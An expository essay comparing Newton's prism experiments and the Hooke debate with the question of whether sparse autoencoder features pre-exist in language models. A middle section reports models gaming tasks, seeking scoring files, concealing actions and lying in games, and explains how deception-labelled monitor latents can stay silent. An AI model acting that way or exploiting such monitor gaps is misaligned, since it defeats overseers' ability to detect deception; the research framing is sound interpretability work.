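# Newton's prism test for pre-existing components, and its use in checking learned model features

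## What it means for a component to be there before it is separated out

Scientists often study a signal by passing it through an instrument that separates it into parts. A prism spreads a beam of white sunlight into a band of colours. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, turns each of those signals into a short list of parts, which people can often name. In both cases, the question is whether the parts were already in the signal or the instrument made them. If they were already there, the colours are evidence about sunlight and the named parts are evidence about the larger network. If the instrument made them, they are at least partly evidence about the prism or the autoencoder.

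Around 1670, natural philosophers disagreed about whether white light already contains colours before a prism separates them. Most theories started from white light and explained how it becomes coloured. René Descartes held that light is pressure passing through an aether of tiny spheres, and that colour comes from the spin the spheres pick up on the way, with faster spin producing red and slower spin blue. Robert Hooke, who ran experiments for the Royal Society in London, thought colour was a distortion of the light pulse itself. Both held a form of the modification view, on which uniform white light changes on its way to the eye, for instance in a prism, and the change produces the colours. Isaac Newton defended the separation view in a letter that the Royal Society printed in 1672. He argued that white sunlight is a mixture of rays that already differ in refrangibility (how strongly a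 given piece of glass bends a ray that meets it at a given angle), and that the prism only sorts them. Fara (2015), in *Newton shows the light*, a commentary on the letter, words Newton's position carefully, writing that colours "already exist (in some sense) in sunlight". The qualifier matters because a reader can accept all of Newton's observations and still be unsure in what sense the colours exist before the light reaches the prism.

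### Activations, features and superposition

A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as Claude, processes text in small pieces called tokens, passing each one through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network has a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The length of this list, often in the thousands, is the number of dimensions at that layer.

Reading an activation one neuron at a time, as if each neuron measured one thing, mostly fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

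Researchers therefore look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern across the whole list of numbers. The working hypothesis, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept corresponds to one direction, which the network adds more strongly the more the concept is present. An activation is then a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength, and the components of that sum are features. People use the word "feature" both for what the network has and for what an instrument reports. Strictly, a model feature is a component that the model itself represents and uses, whether or not anyone has found it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, similarly requires a feature to be causally relevant to the concept as well as predictive of it. The survey treats the linear hypothesis as an approximation that holds in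 some settings and fails in others.

A layer with a thousand dimensions can have at most a thousand directions at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent many more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Two small examples in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) show how this can work.

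A single number h can store two features, each either on or off, if the first adds 1 to h and the second subtracts 1. A positive h then means the first is on, and a negative h means the second is on. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel. If each feature is on independently for one input in a hundred, both are on for one input in ten thousand.

Suppose three features lie in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one is active, at positive strength t, measuring along its own direction gives t, and measuring along either of the others gives −t/2. Setting negative values to zero then recovers all three strengths exactly. But if all three are equally active, they sum to zero, which is also what the network holds when none is active, so no method of reading the features can distinguish the two cases. Superposition therefore works only when features are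 sparse, meaning that few are active at any one time.

Superposition is established in toy networks, whose directions a researcher can inspect, but it is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. Neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons, and methods designed to undo superposition can return interpretable directions even when there is no superposition.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

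A linear probe starts from a property that somebody has named. The researcher collects activations from inputs with and without the property, then fits a single direction v and an offset c so that v·h + c is high for the first group and low for the second. If the probe succeeds, information about the property is present in the activation, but the network may not use it. The information can also be present when the probe scores poorly. In the example with two features in one number, the best linear readout captures only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, while the rule about positive and negative values captures nearly all of it.

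A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts with no named property at all. It rewrites each activation h as

h = b + f₁(h)·d₁ + f₂(h)·d₂ + … + e

where each dᵢ is a direction from a large learned dictionary, each fᵢ(h) is that direction's strength on this input, b is a constant offset and e is the error, whatever the sum fails to capture. The strengths come from a simple encoder: a weighted sum of the numbers in h, plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. Each learned unit, with its direction and its strength on every input, is a latent. Much of the literature calls latents "features", which assumes the answer to the question at issue.

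Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to make this quantity small, on average over a great many activations:

‖e‖² + λ·(f₁(h) + f₂(h) + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, which researchers call an L1 penalty, grows with the total of the strengths and so pushes most of them to exactly zero. λ sets how heavily the penalty counts relative to the error. An SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match, so researchers usually prevent this by holding every direction at length one. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths.

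Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a one-layer model with 512 neurons, training dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. After training, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate a latent most strongly and gives it a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

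The training objective rewards only a short and accurate description of the activations, and does not refer to what the larger network does next. Bricken and colleagues point this out, and treat the downstream effects of a latent as a separate source of validation. They also ask whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They do not choose between these views, though they think the recurrence of similar latents in different models is some evidence that models are composed of features.

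### Three claims that sound like one

The claim that a component was already there can mean at least three things, and these require quite different evidence.

The weakest is the sum claim, that the signal can be written as a sum in which the component appears. Almost any component meets this condition. Twelve is 7 plus 5, but it is also 6 plus 6, so the arithmetic doesn't show that 12 contained a 7 before it was split. Likewise, for any activation h and any direction d, even one chosen at random, h = d + (h − d). The fact that an instrument's parts add up to the original is therefore little evidence that they were there beforehand, unless something restricts which parts are allowed, or how many.

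The privilege claim is that this way of writing the signal is better than the alternatives by some standard other than the taste of whoever writes it. For numbers, a rule can provide that standard. If only powers of two are allowed, each at most once, 12 can be written only as 8 plus 4. For activations the usual rule is sparsity, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that it can single out one dictionary of a given size. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a dictionary of M, that the directions are distinct enough for their strengths to be recovered, and that the inputs cover every combination of K features in enough variety. Then no other dictionary of M directions can represent every activation using at most K of them, and no dictionary of any size can do so using fewer. A dictionary with fewer than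 M directions needs at least 2K of them for some activation.

Their informal version concerns vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every morning might save a word by coining "sidewalktree". That saving disappears when they see a tree alone, because they then need two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for tree and sidewalk are more efficient if one sometimes appears without the other. If the two always appeared together, no amount of data could separate them.

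This result is strong, but it assumes that the features exist. Peng and colleagues say that it does not prove they do, and that one might even take so strong a conclusion as evidence against the hypothesis, since SAEs that differ only in their random initialization learn different latents. Real SAEs also have some reconstruction error, which the theorem does not allow. Another theorem in the paper covers approximate dictionaries that are too small, but it also assumes that the features exist.

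The strongest of the three is the unit claim, that the system that produces or receives the signal handles the component as one thing. Suppose the twelve are eggs that arrive in two boxes of six. The packing line fills boxes of six and the shop sells them by the box, so 6 plus 6 describes how the eggs were handled. The powers-of-two rule still permits only 8 plus 4, though nobody grouped the eggs that way. A decomposition can therefore be unique under a good rule and still have no part in how the system works.

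In a language model, the earlier layers produce an activation and the later layers receive it, so the unit claim is about what those layers compute with. The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…* gives a hypothetical case in which an SAE would get this wrong. A model is trained on a large collection of text that excludes Wikipedia, and an SAE is then trained on the model's activations over text that includes it. The SAE may well learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation format, because such a latent helps compress those activations. But the format was absent from the model's training data, so training gave the model no reason to set aside a direction for it, and the latent would reflect the SAE's data instead. The post does not test this experimentally, and the model might have a more general feature for citation formats that the latent partly tracks.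 Still, the gap between what helps compress activations and what the model computes with follows directly from the SAE's training objective.

Shi and colleagues make similar but finer distinctions, with six levels of claim about a feature. Their level of "identification", at which a method has recovered the directions, belongs with the privilege claim. "Causal deployment", at which intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, belongs with the unit claim. They note that a researcher can read a feature's value without determining its direction, and that recovering a direction does not establish how the network uses it. Evidence for the unit claim can also be incomplete, because a researcher may find a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests but, as Barez and colleagues observe, miss other structures that matter just as much to refusal.

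### Relying on a latent labelled "deception"

These distinctions matter in practice because companies already use latents as alarms. In its 2026 system card (a safety report published with a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes choosing SAE latents for deception, reward hacking and other worrying concepts, and running them over sampled training transcripts. It flagged a transcript when a latent's peak strength reached the 99th percentile of a comparison set. In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" latent was active while the model searched the file system for files about how its task would be scored. In other cases, which Anthropic had to filter out, the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it. When Templeton and colleagues first reported deception latents in a large model, they warned that knowing about lies,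 being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

False alarms from a "deception" latent take time to read. An inactive latent is harder to interpret, because it is reassuring only if the model's deception has to pass through it, which is a unit claim. A label cannot establish that claim. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that even an accurate description of the texts on which a latent fires leaves open what changes in the model's computation when someone suppresses it. Successful prediction does not establish the claim either. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) reports internal signals that predict an agent's deceptive behaviour before the agent acts, and treats them as predictors of behaviour, not as direct evidence of deceptive intent.

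There is some evidence that latents labelled as deception-related can stay inactive when a model lies. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, put 38 models into a game in which the player does best by lying about which side it is on, and every model lied at least once. In the model whose latents they monitored during the game, those labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one, for "secrecy in interactions", fired reliably. In a second model, turning the deception-labelled latents all the way down did not stop the lying, although doing the same to a latent for bananas stopped the model mentioning bananas. The study is preliminary, with between 2 and 30 runs per model, and it does not establish whether the labels were wrong or whether no single latent corresponds to strategic lying. In a separate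 insider-trading test, latents analysed in bulk, without labels, did separate the responses that made the trade from those that refused. But the latents that separated them best concerned things like securities regulation and trade-execution code, so they may have been tracking the subject of the response more than its honesty.

The forum post on SAE features describes how such a failure could happen. An SAE trained on a model playing the board game Risk might find a "strategic deception" latent even though the model actually uses a feature for power dynamics, because the deceptions in that game happen to cluster together. A monitor built on the latent would work well on Risk but miss deception that arises from the power dynamics feature in other settings.

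Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, finds the same ambiguity in the Mythos card for directions that researchers extracted by naming emotions in advance. Activity along the desperation direction rises before the model games a task and drops once it has found a shortcut. The model may have something that functions like desperation and drives its behavior, or it may represent its situation (how few options are left, whether anyone is watching), with the emotion direction picking up only the part that people usually describe in emotional words. Most of the published results fit both readings, since the extraction method will find any direction that correlates with emotional stories. The card reports SAE latents but no emotion readings for the episodes in which the model concealed what it had done. If the emotion directions turned out not to change in those episodes,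 a monitor that tracked only desperation would have missed the concealment.

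## Newton's experiments, step by step

Newton based his case on a series of experiments, which he described in a letter to the Royal Society in 1672, a reply to Hooke later that year and a book in 1704. Each rules out a different way in which the prism might have produced the colours by itself. The letter reads as if every experiment grew out of a doubt left by the one before. According to Fara, Newton tidied the story by leaving out the dead ends. He also left out details such as the type of glass and the shape of the prisms, so readers had great trouble repeating his results.

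In an earlier notebook, under the heading *Experiments wth ye Prisme*, Newton describes a simpler experiment. He drew a line on black paper, half of it blue and half deep red, and looked at it through a prism. The line appeared broken in two, with the blue half shifted further, showing that the glass bent blue light more than red. This links colour to bending, but it doesn't show whether the difference was already in the light or was created by the prism.

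### An image five times too long

In his 1672 letter, *New Theory about Light and Colors*, Newton describes letting sunlight into a dark room through a quarter-inch hole in the window shutter. A prism at the hole cast the colours on a wall 22 feet away. The image was 13¼ inches long and 2⅝ inches wide, with straight sides and rounded ends, instead of the circle Newton had expected.

His reason was the accepted law of refraction. When a ray passes from air into glass, the sines of its angles outside and inside the glass have a fixed ratio, which everyone assumed was the same for all light. The sun appears about 31 minutes of arc across (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree), so rays from its opposite edges cross at the hole at that angle and spread apart beyond it. Newton turned the prism until the light bent equally on entering and leaving. In that position, rays that arrive 31 minutes apart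 should leave about 31 minutes apart, so the prism should shift the sun's round image without stretching it. In *Experiment and mathematics in Newton's theory of color* (1984), Shapiro points out that many people experimented with prisms in the seventeenth century, but sending a narrow round beam through one in this position was new and by no means obvious.

The measurements give the size of the discrepancy. Taking the width of the hole off both dimensions leaves 13 inches by 2⅜, at a distance of 264 inches:

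breadth: 2⅜ ÷ 264, an angle of about 31 minutes

length: 13 ÷ 264, an angle of about 2 degrees 49 minutes

The breadth was therefore just what the sun's disc should give, and the length was more than five times too great.

Newton then tested the ordinary explanations. He sent the light through thicker and thinner parts of the glass and through holes of different sizes. He also put the prism outside the shutter, so that the light bent before the hole narrowed it. The colours looked the same each time, which ruled out the thickness of the glass and the shadow at the edge of the hole as causes.

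Newton tested whether rays from different parts of the sun met the glass at angles different enough to stretch the image. He first calculated how strongly the glass refracted. The prism's angle was 63°12′ and it turned the light through 44°56′. In the symmetrical position, the angle outside the glass is half the sum of these, 54°4′, and the angle inside is half the prism's angle, 31°36′. The ratio of their sines is about 1.55, or 31 to 20. Using that ratio, he traced two rays from opposite edges of the sun and found that they should leave the prism about 31 minutes apart. Because this calculation relied on the sine law, which was itself in question, he also tested the idea directly by turning the prism back and forth by four or five degrees. The colours hardly moved on the wall. Since a change of several degrees made so little difference, the half degree between the sun's edges could not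 account for the extra two degrees in the image's length.

He also considered whether the rays might curve after leaving the prism, as a tennis ball does when a slanting racket sets it spinning. But he saw no curve, and the image grew longer in proportion to its distance, as it would if the rays travelled in straight lines.

Newton also tested whether flaws in the glass lengthened the image. He placed a second, similar prism after the first, turned the opposite way. The second prism should cancel any regular effect of the first, but irregular effects should add up because the light passes through twice as much faulty glass. The image came out round, as if the light had gone through neither prism. This ruled out flaws in the glass but did not identify the regular cause, because the second prism might also reverse a regular change that the first had made to the light.

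### Two boards and two prisms

Newton called the next arrangement the *experimentum crucis*, or crucial experiment. He put a board with a small hole close behind the prism at the window, another board with a small hole about 12 feet further on, and a second prism behind the far board. He then slowly turned the first prism by hand so that different parts of the coloured image fell in turn on the far hole. The boards and the second prism stayed where they were, so the light that got through always met the second prism at the same angle. He watched where this light landed on the wall.

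The light that bent most in the first prism, at one end of the image, also bent most in the second. Chance can't explain this, because if the first prism had scattered identical rays at random, those that landed at that end would not have consistently bent more than the others in the second prism. Differences in the angle of arrival can't explain it either, because the two holes fixed that angle. Newton concluded that light consists of "Rays differently refrangible".

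Newton had tested light that had already been through one prism, so his result didn't rule out Hooke's rival account, in which refraction itself produces the difference. Fara adds that critics soon complained it was unclear which two hypotheses the crucial experiment was meant to decide between.

The 1672 account of this experiment reports only unequal bending and does not mention colour. The claim that a separated colour never changes comes several pages later, as the third of thirteen numbered propositions, and Newton supports it with separate evidence. Popular accounts tend to merge the two. Esposito (2019) quotes Newton's words about bending, then describes the beam as changing position but not colour. That paper, *The colours of Newton's Opticks*, reports on Italian high-school students who repeated ten of the prism experiments. The students did see both results, though they found the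 experiment difficult. They needed an extra lens to focus the beam, and in practice could pick out only red and blue.

Newton had seen both as well. In a notebook passage that Esposito quotes for another of the ten experiments, he set a second prism five or six yards from the first and noted that blue rays bent more than red, and that purely red rays made no colours but red. These are different findings. Unequal bending means the second prism puts the light in the same order as the first, while unchanged colour means the selected light has no further colours to separate. Light from the red end could bend least overall and still spread into a small spectrum of its own, passing the first test but failing the second.

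For the third proposition, Newton listed the ways he had tried to change a separated colour. He had refracted it again, reflected it from bodies that look a different colour by daylight, and passed it through coloured materials and through the thin film of air between two glass plates pressed together. The light became brighter or fainter, but its colour never changed. *The First Book of Opticks. Part II* (1704) adds a long list of things he held in light of a single colour, including red lead, gold, grass, violets, soap bubbles and peacock feathers. They all looked red in red light and blue in blue light, though some were brighter than others. This counts against the idea that refraction and reflection make colours by altering light, because if they did, a further refraction or reflection should alter it further.

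According to Shapiro, Newton made the claim that colours never change a proposition only when he revised his Cambridge lectures on optics, after realising that he could use it in a proof about sunlight. If colours never change, and sunlight shows colours after refraction, then the colours must have been in it before. The premise is hard to defend because sunlight looks white before the prism and coloured afterwards, so its colour appears to change. Newton tried to reformulate the proof in 1673, in the early 1690s and in 1703. He eventually accepted that no experiment could establish that the colour of direct sunlight never changes.

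### Crossed prisms

A prism might still lengthen the image by splitting each ray into a fan of diverging rays. In his 1672 reply to Hooke, *Answer to some Considerations upon his Doctrine of Light and Colors*, Newton addresses this possibility with an experiment he had left out of the letter. He placed the second prism at right angles to the first, so that one spread the light upwards and the other sideways.

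Suppose that the first prism moves a ray a distance u up the wall, measured from where the least-bent rays land, and that the second moves it a distance s to the side. If prisms split rays, the second should spread every point of the long image sideways by as much as the first spread the round image upwards. Then u and s would vary independently, and the image would fill a square. If instead each ray has its own refrangibility, a ray that moves far up also moves far to the side. With two equal prisms, s equals u for every ray, and the image is a narrow band at 45 degrees.

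Newton saw the narrow band, as regularly oblong as before and leaning at 45 degrees to both prisms. He then turned the second prism to other positions. The breadth of the image always matched the sun's diameter, and only the length changed, growing when the two prisms bent the light in the same direction and shrinking when they bent it in opposite directions. The earlier trial, in which an inverted prism made the image round again, is one setting of this experiment. Later he added a third prism and sometimes a fourth, and the rays that bent most in the first bent most in all of them.

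Because the second prism had not widened the image, Newton cautiously concluded that "at least" the light falling on that prism must already be a collection of unequally refrangible rays. He extended this conclusion to sunlight using the symmetry of the result. The image leaned equally towards both prisms, so both had acted by the same constant law. If the second prism only sorts rays, it is reasonable to think that the first does too. This is a strong argument from likeness, but it involves no observation of the light before it meets any glass.

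### From colours back to white

The last experiment in the 1672 letter recombines the separated colours into white. A prism spreads light from a hole about a third of an inch wide. Four or five feet beyond the prism, a broad lens bends all the colours towards one another so that they meet ten or twelve feet past the lens. Newton told his readers to move a sheet of white paper back and forth through the place where the colours meet. As the paper moves away from the lens, the colours draw together and fade into white. Beyond that point they separate again, in the opposite order.

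The return to white shows that light can look white while being a mixture. The reversed order also shows that the rays passed straight through the meeting place, each keeping its colour. If the colours had merged there into one uniform white light, that light would have had to split again, with no prism there, into exactly the colours that went in. Newton told Hooke that this would require a "double impossibility", first making unlike motions uniform and then making the uniform motion unlike again.

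In a variation from 1704, Newton tested the white spot by tilting the paper. Paper at a very oblique angle to the beam catches rays from one end of the spectrum more squarely than rays from the other, and so reflects them more strongly. When Newton tilted the paper one way, the spot turned blue, indigo and then violet, and when he tilted it the other way, it turned yellow, orange and red. If meeting had given every ray the quality of producing white, tilting the paper should only have made the spot brighter or dimmer.

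All this concerns white light that Newton had made himself. In Shapiro's account, Newton recognised that he could not prove directly that the colours are innate to sunlight, so he argued from similarity. He made white light out of colours and showed that it resembled sunlight in every property he could test. To do this he designed an instrument, with two prisms and a lens on a wooden beam, that split sunlight into colours and recombined them.

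If a mixture of colours looks like sunlight to the eye, that is only weak evidence that it has the same components. In 1672 Newton held that white requires all the primary colours, but by 1704 he thought that four or five would probably do, and was not sure about three. If so, a white that the eye cannot tell from sunlight may lack most of sunlight's components. A prism can distinguish the two whites, since a mixture of four colours should spread into four patches with gaps between them. Newton thought the distinction had little practical importance, because the whites found in nature contain every sort of ray.

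### Blocking one colour

At the lens, Newton could also remove one colour without affecting the others. He reported in 1672 that blocking any colour there changes the white to the colour of the remaining light. In his 1704 book, the spot turns orange when violet, blue and green are blocked, and it turns green when red and violet are blocked. In both cases, letting the missing colours through again restored the white. When he blocked everything but red, the spot was red, so passing through the point where the colours meet does not by itself turn light white.

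He then looked at the white spot through another prism held close to his eye, which spread the light into colours again. When an assistant blocked one colour at the lens, the same colour vanished from the new spectrum. In the 1704 version, he repeatedly blocked and unblocked the red, and the red in the new spectrum disappeared and returned while the violet stayed the same. Blocking the blue removed the blue and left the red unchanged.

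This rules out the possibility that the second prism was making new colours out of a uniform white. If it had been, removing some light at the lens might have dimmed the spectrum or altered all of it, but there would have been no reason for only the red to disappear. Newton inferred that the rays had remained distinct within the white. To see whether the crossing rays affected one another, he also moved the paper past the place where they met and blocked red there. The violet on the paper did not change.

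Two further experiments in the 1704 book test rival explanations that the lens experiment cannot rule out. One is the old opinion that colours come from the boundary between light and shadow. According to Esposito, Descartes believed that a prism makes colours only if something such as a shadow limits the light. Newton used a very large prism, a slit no more than a fortieth of an inch wide, and a wire about a tenth of an inch thick to block individual colours. He could remove any one of them and leave the rest unchanged on the paper. With larger obstacles he could put any colour next to the shadow, or leave it alone with shadow on both sides. Each colour stayed the same whatever it bordered, so the border was not producing it.

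In the other experiment, Newton tied two prisms together to make a block with parallel outer faces. Sunlight passing through such a block comes out white and in the direction it entered, because the bending at one face cancels the bending at the other. When light strikes the surface between the two prisms at a slanting enough angle, the surface reflects it instead of letting it through. As Newton turned the block in the beam, this happened to violet first and red last, so the light coming out changed from white to yellow, orange and then red. A third prism beyond the block spread this light into a spectrum, which lost the reflected colours one after another until only red was left.

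The red was also visible in the beam before it reached the third prism, so Newton argues that this prism could not have made it. Because he was taking colours out of white light that no prism had yet spread into a spectrum, this is better evidence about sunlight than anything he did at the lens. It still depends on the assumption that two refractions that cancel in direction leave the light unchanged.

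### Colours that arrive at different times

Colours might still make white by acting on one another where they fall together on the paper. To test this, Newton proposed in his reply to Hooke that a wheel with broad cogs be placed between the prism and the white spot, so that a cog blocked about half the colours while the rest passed through a gap. When the wheel turns slowly, the colours appear one after another on the same part of the paper, but when it turns too fast for the eye to separate them, the paper looks white.

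The paper never receives all the colours at once. Colours that arrive at different times cannot have blended into a uniform light unless, in Newton's words, "things that exist not at the same time may notwithstanding act on one another". He also noticed that at a moderate speed, a person looking at the paper through a prism could see the colours follow one another, while a bystander without a prism saw white.

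By 1704 Newton had replaced the wheel with a comb of sixteen teeth, each about an inch and a half wide with gaps of about two inches, which he moved across the lens. The result was the same, and this time he explained why we see white. Each colour leaves an impression that outlasts it, which is also why a burning coal whirled in a circle looks like a ring of fire. These impressions combine into a sensation of white, although the light itself is never white.

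When Newton held that sunlight contains colours before it reaches the prism, he meant that it contains rays with different lasting dispositions, both to bend and to produce sensations of colour. Rays, he wrote in the same book, "to speak properly are not coloured". They have only a power to stir up a sensation of one colour or another. He preferred terms such as "red-making" for the rays and placed the redness itself in the observer.

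### Two greens that look alike

Yellow and blue light together make a green that may look just like a green from the middle of the spectrum, so the eye is a poor guide to what a beam contains. Newton gave Hooke a test for telling the two greens apart. The experimenter casts the green light on a white wall and puts a prism in its path. If the light bends uniformly and stays green, the colour is simple. If it spreads into blue, yellow or other colours, it is compound and consists of those colours. The test also works on objects. Seen through a prism, an object of compound green looks blurred, with coloured fringes, while one of simple green stays sharp and green to its edges.

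White fails this test more thoroughly than any other colour. Every white object shows coloured fringes when seen through a prism, so Newton classed white as the most compound colour. He also held that no liquid or other body has a wholly simple colour in daylight. The 1704 book gives the same account of orange, which may be a single sort of ray or a mixture of red and yellow. It adds that heavily mixed colours look paler, and that mixing red and violet makes purples unlike any colour in the spectrum.

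Newton took some time to define the distinction properly. In his reply to Hooke, he calls a colour simple if no art can change it and its rays are all alike refrangible. (The printed text has "not alike", evidently a slip, since a page later he describes simple green as having rays that are alike.) The first condition makes it true by definition that simple colours never change, so no experiment can support that claim. Shapiro reports that the first version of the lectures did not define the terms at all, and that Newton solved the problem in 1673, in a restatement for the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens, by defining simple colours through refrangibility alone. The claim that such light also keeps its colour is then separate from the definition, and an experiment could show it to be false.

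### Imperfect separation and stray light

Anyone who tries these tests with a single prism will probably see the separated colours change, as Newton warned in the letter. The room must be very dark, because scattered light mixes with the chosen colour and makes it compound. One prism, used as he had described, also does not separate the colours well enough, and colours that are still mixed will change in proportion to the mixture.

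Newton gave two examples of how imperfectly separated colours can mislead. When yellow light from an ordinary spectrum falls on bise, a blue pigment, the pigment looks rather green instead of yellow, because the light still contains green rays and bise reflects green more strongly than yellow. In the second example, someone blocks the red and tries to get red from the remaining light. This should be impossible, but some red may well appear, because red rays are thinly scattered through the neighbouring yellow and perhaps the green. The experimenter has to separate the colours better at the start, block the neighbouring colours too, or allow for the red that slipped through.

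Each sort of ray makes its own round image of the sun on the wall, and the spectrum is a row of these overlapping discs. In the image of 1672, each disc was 2⅝ inches across, and their centres were spread over 10⅝ inches. A point in the middle of the spectrum therefore received light from about a quarter of the whole range of refrangibility, so its colour was far from simple.

The remedy is to shrink the discs without bringing their centres closer together. Newton later did this by putting a lens just in front of the prism, so that each sort of ray made an image of a tiny hole instead of the sun. With a hole a tenth of an inch wide, he got a spectrum about six inches long and a twelfth of an inch broad, in which each point received roughly a seventieth of the full range of rays. A little stray light was still enough to spoil faint colours such as indigo and violet.

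Newton could have used these warnings to blame impurity whenever a supposedly simple colour changed. His claim can still be tested because he said how large the change should be. It should be in proportion to the mixture, so it should shrink as the separation improves, and a change that stayed the same size in purer and purer light would count against him. When he refracted small parts of his best spectrum again, he could see no change in their colours. He admitted that this light was "not absolutely homogeneal" and that some small change must therefore take place, but he argued that a change too small to see should count as none when colours are judged by eye.

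## Hooke's objection that the prism makes the colours, and Newton's answer

Hooke replied within days of Newton's letter being read at the Royal Society in February 1672. He accepted the observations, which agreed with hundreds of his own trials, but denied that they proved Newton's conclusion. He granted that Newton's theory could explain every phenomenon of colour, but did not think it was as certain as a mathematical proof. He claimed to have two or three other theories, besides his own, that would explain the phenomena equally well.

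### The organ and its bellows

Hooke held a fairly definite form of the modification view. In his theory, light is a simple pulse that travels through a uniform medium with its front at right angles to its path, and this undisturbed pulse is white. When the pulse meets glass at a slant, a second motion disturbs the first and the front tilts. The ray widens from a line into a thin triangle. One side of the triangle produces the sensation of red and the other blue, and all the colours in between are dilutions and mixtures of those two.

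On this theory, Hooke saw no need for the colours to be in sunlight before it reached the prism, just as the notes of an organ need not be in the air of its bellows. The air is necessary for the sound, but the pipe determines the note. He also compared a ray to a string stretched between the lamp and the eye, with the refracting surface as a finger pressing on it. The string does not move on one side of the finger but vibrates on the other. Hooke admitted that one could imagine all the vibrations dormant in the motionless part, but he found it more natural to think they were not there.

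Newton objected that Hooke's organ comparison began before there was any sound. To speak of sounds in the bellows, he replied, is like speaking of light in a piece of wood before anyone sets fire to it. Sunlight on its way to a prism is already light, so it should be compared with sound that is already in the air, such as all the pipes of an organ playing at once. Neither comparison is evidence, because each assumes its author's answer. Sunlight resembles the air in the bellows if it is uniform, and the sound of all the pipes if it is a mixture.

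### Why recombination cannot decide

Hooke's theory accounts for most of what Newton reported in 1672. In his account, a separated colour survives further refractions because the disturbance that the glass adds to the light lasts until a contrary motion cancels it. White returns when the colours come together because a refraction that destroys the added motion restores the light to what Hooke called its "primitive whiteness and simplicity".

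Both theories therefore predict recombination. Someone can bend a wire and then straighten it, but that doesn't show that the bend was in the wire from the start.

According to *How many colours?*, a study of their debate, Hooke and Newton also interpreted the crucial experiment differently. Hooke focused on the fact that red light stayed red in the second prism, which did not show where the red had come from. Newton focused on the angles of refraction, so to draw conclusions about colour he also had to assume that each degree of refrangibility corresponds to one colour. His interpretation is more precise, but it does not answer Hooke's objection, because the first prism might have created the differences in refrangibility too.

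Hooke also admitted that he could conceive of white as a compound of the motions that make up all the other colours, since thousands of motions can add up to one straight and uniform motion. "But I see no necessity of it," he wrote. He mentioned Descartes, who had explained refraction by dividing a motion into parts. One can describe a ball rolling north-east as moving north and east at the same time, whether it received two pushes or one. Hooke in effect granted the sum claim but denied that anything stronger followed from it.

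### Newton's deduction and its gap

Newton gave a more formal argument in 1673, in the second of two replies to Huygens. Newton, in *Mr. Newtons Answer to the foregoing Letter*, sets out five definitions and ten propositions. The last five propositions make up a deduction, which runs as follows in modern words:

1. Rays of light do not act on one another as they pass through the same medium.
2. Refraction does not change the qualities of the rays.
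3. The still medium next to the rays does not change them afterwards either.
4. Refraction therefore cannot bring a simple colour out of light unless that colour was already mixed into it.
5. Sunlight is therefore a mixture of an indefinite variety of simple colours.

The last step also uses two earlier propositions, that sunlight consists of rays of every degree of refrangibility and that rays of different refrangibility show different colours once separated. Newton called both propositions matters of fact.

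The deduction is weakest in its support for the second and third premises. Newton wrote that both are plain in simple light, and his work with second prisms had shown this. He then extended them to mixed light, which is several simple lights travelling together. By the first premise, none of these lights affects the others, so if refraction changes none of them alone, it changes none of them in the mixture. This reasoning is sound for mixtures, but it applies to sunlight only if sunlight is a mixture, which the deduction is supposed to prove.

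The simple light in these trials had already been through a prism, so the trials may not show what a prism does to light on its first pass. Similarly, wool that has shrunk in one hot wash may not shrink in the next. Someone who tested only washed wool might conclude that hot water never shrinks wool, and therefore that a jersey that is too small after its first wash was already too small before it.

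The proposition about refrangibility does not fill this gap. Hooke agreed that sunlight spreads into unequally bent rays at a prism. If the proposition also means that the rays were unequal before they reached the prism, it is half of what Newton had to prove. Someone could accept that half and still suppose that each ray was colourless until its first refraction.

Lampert (2021), in *Newton's experimental proofs*, argues that Newton used rules of inductive reasoning to identify the properties of light from the properties of the experiments, rather than deriving his theorems from hypotheses. This is a fairer description of the step from separated light to sunlight, which depends on the rule that like effects have like causes. The rule is a good one, but a conclusion that depends on it is less certain than a deduced one, and Newton had claimed certainty.

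### What remained open to Hooke

The crossed prisms made Hooke's position harder to defend, because the second prism did not split the rays again. Hooke could reply that refraction splits only simple pulses, and that the first prism had already disturbed them. But Newton found it unintelligible that glass should split a simple pulse and then never split the disturbed ones in later refractions.

Hooke also had to explain why the second of two equal prisms separated the colours by as much as the first. On his view, the first prism created the differences and the second only responded to them, so he needed a reason for the two amounts to match for every colour.

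The interception experiments and the toothed wheel count against another part of Hooke's theory, the claim that colours unite into one simple motion when they make white. In those experiments at least, the white was a mixture. But Hooke could have given up that claim and still held that sunlight is uniform until it first meets glass.

Hooke would then have had two kinds of white light, a mixed kind that experimenters make and a simple kind that comes from the sun, with no known test to tell them apart. Several examples in Newton's reply make this position look unattractive. Hooke had asked to see coloured bodies combine into a white one, and Newton offered a froth of small bubbles lit by several colours. The froth looks white to the naked eye, but a good microscope shows the separate colours on each bubble.

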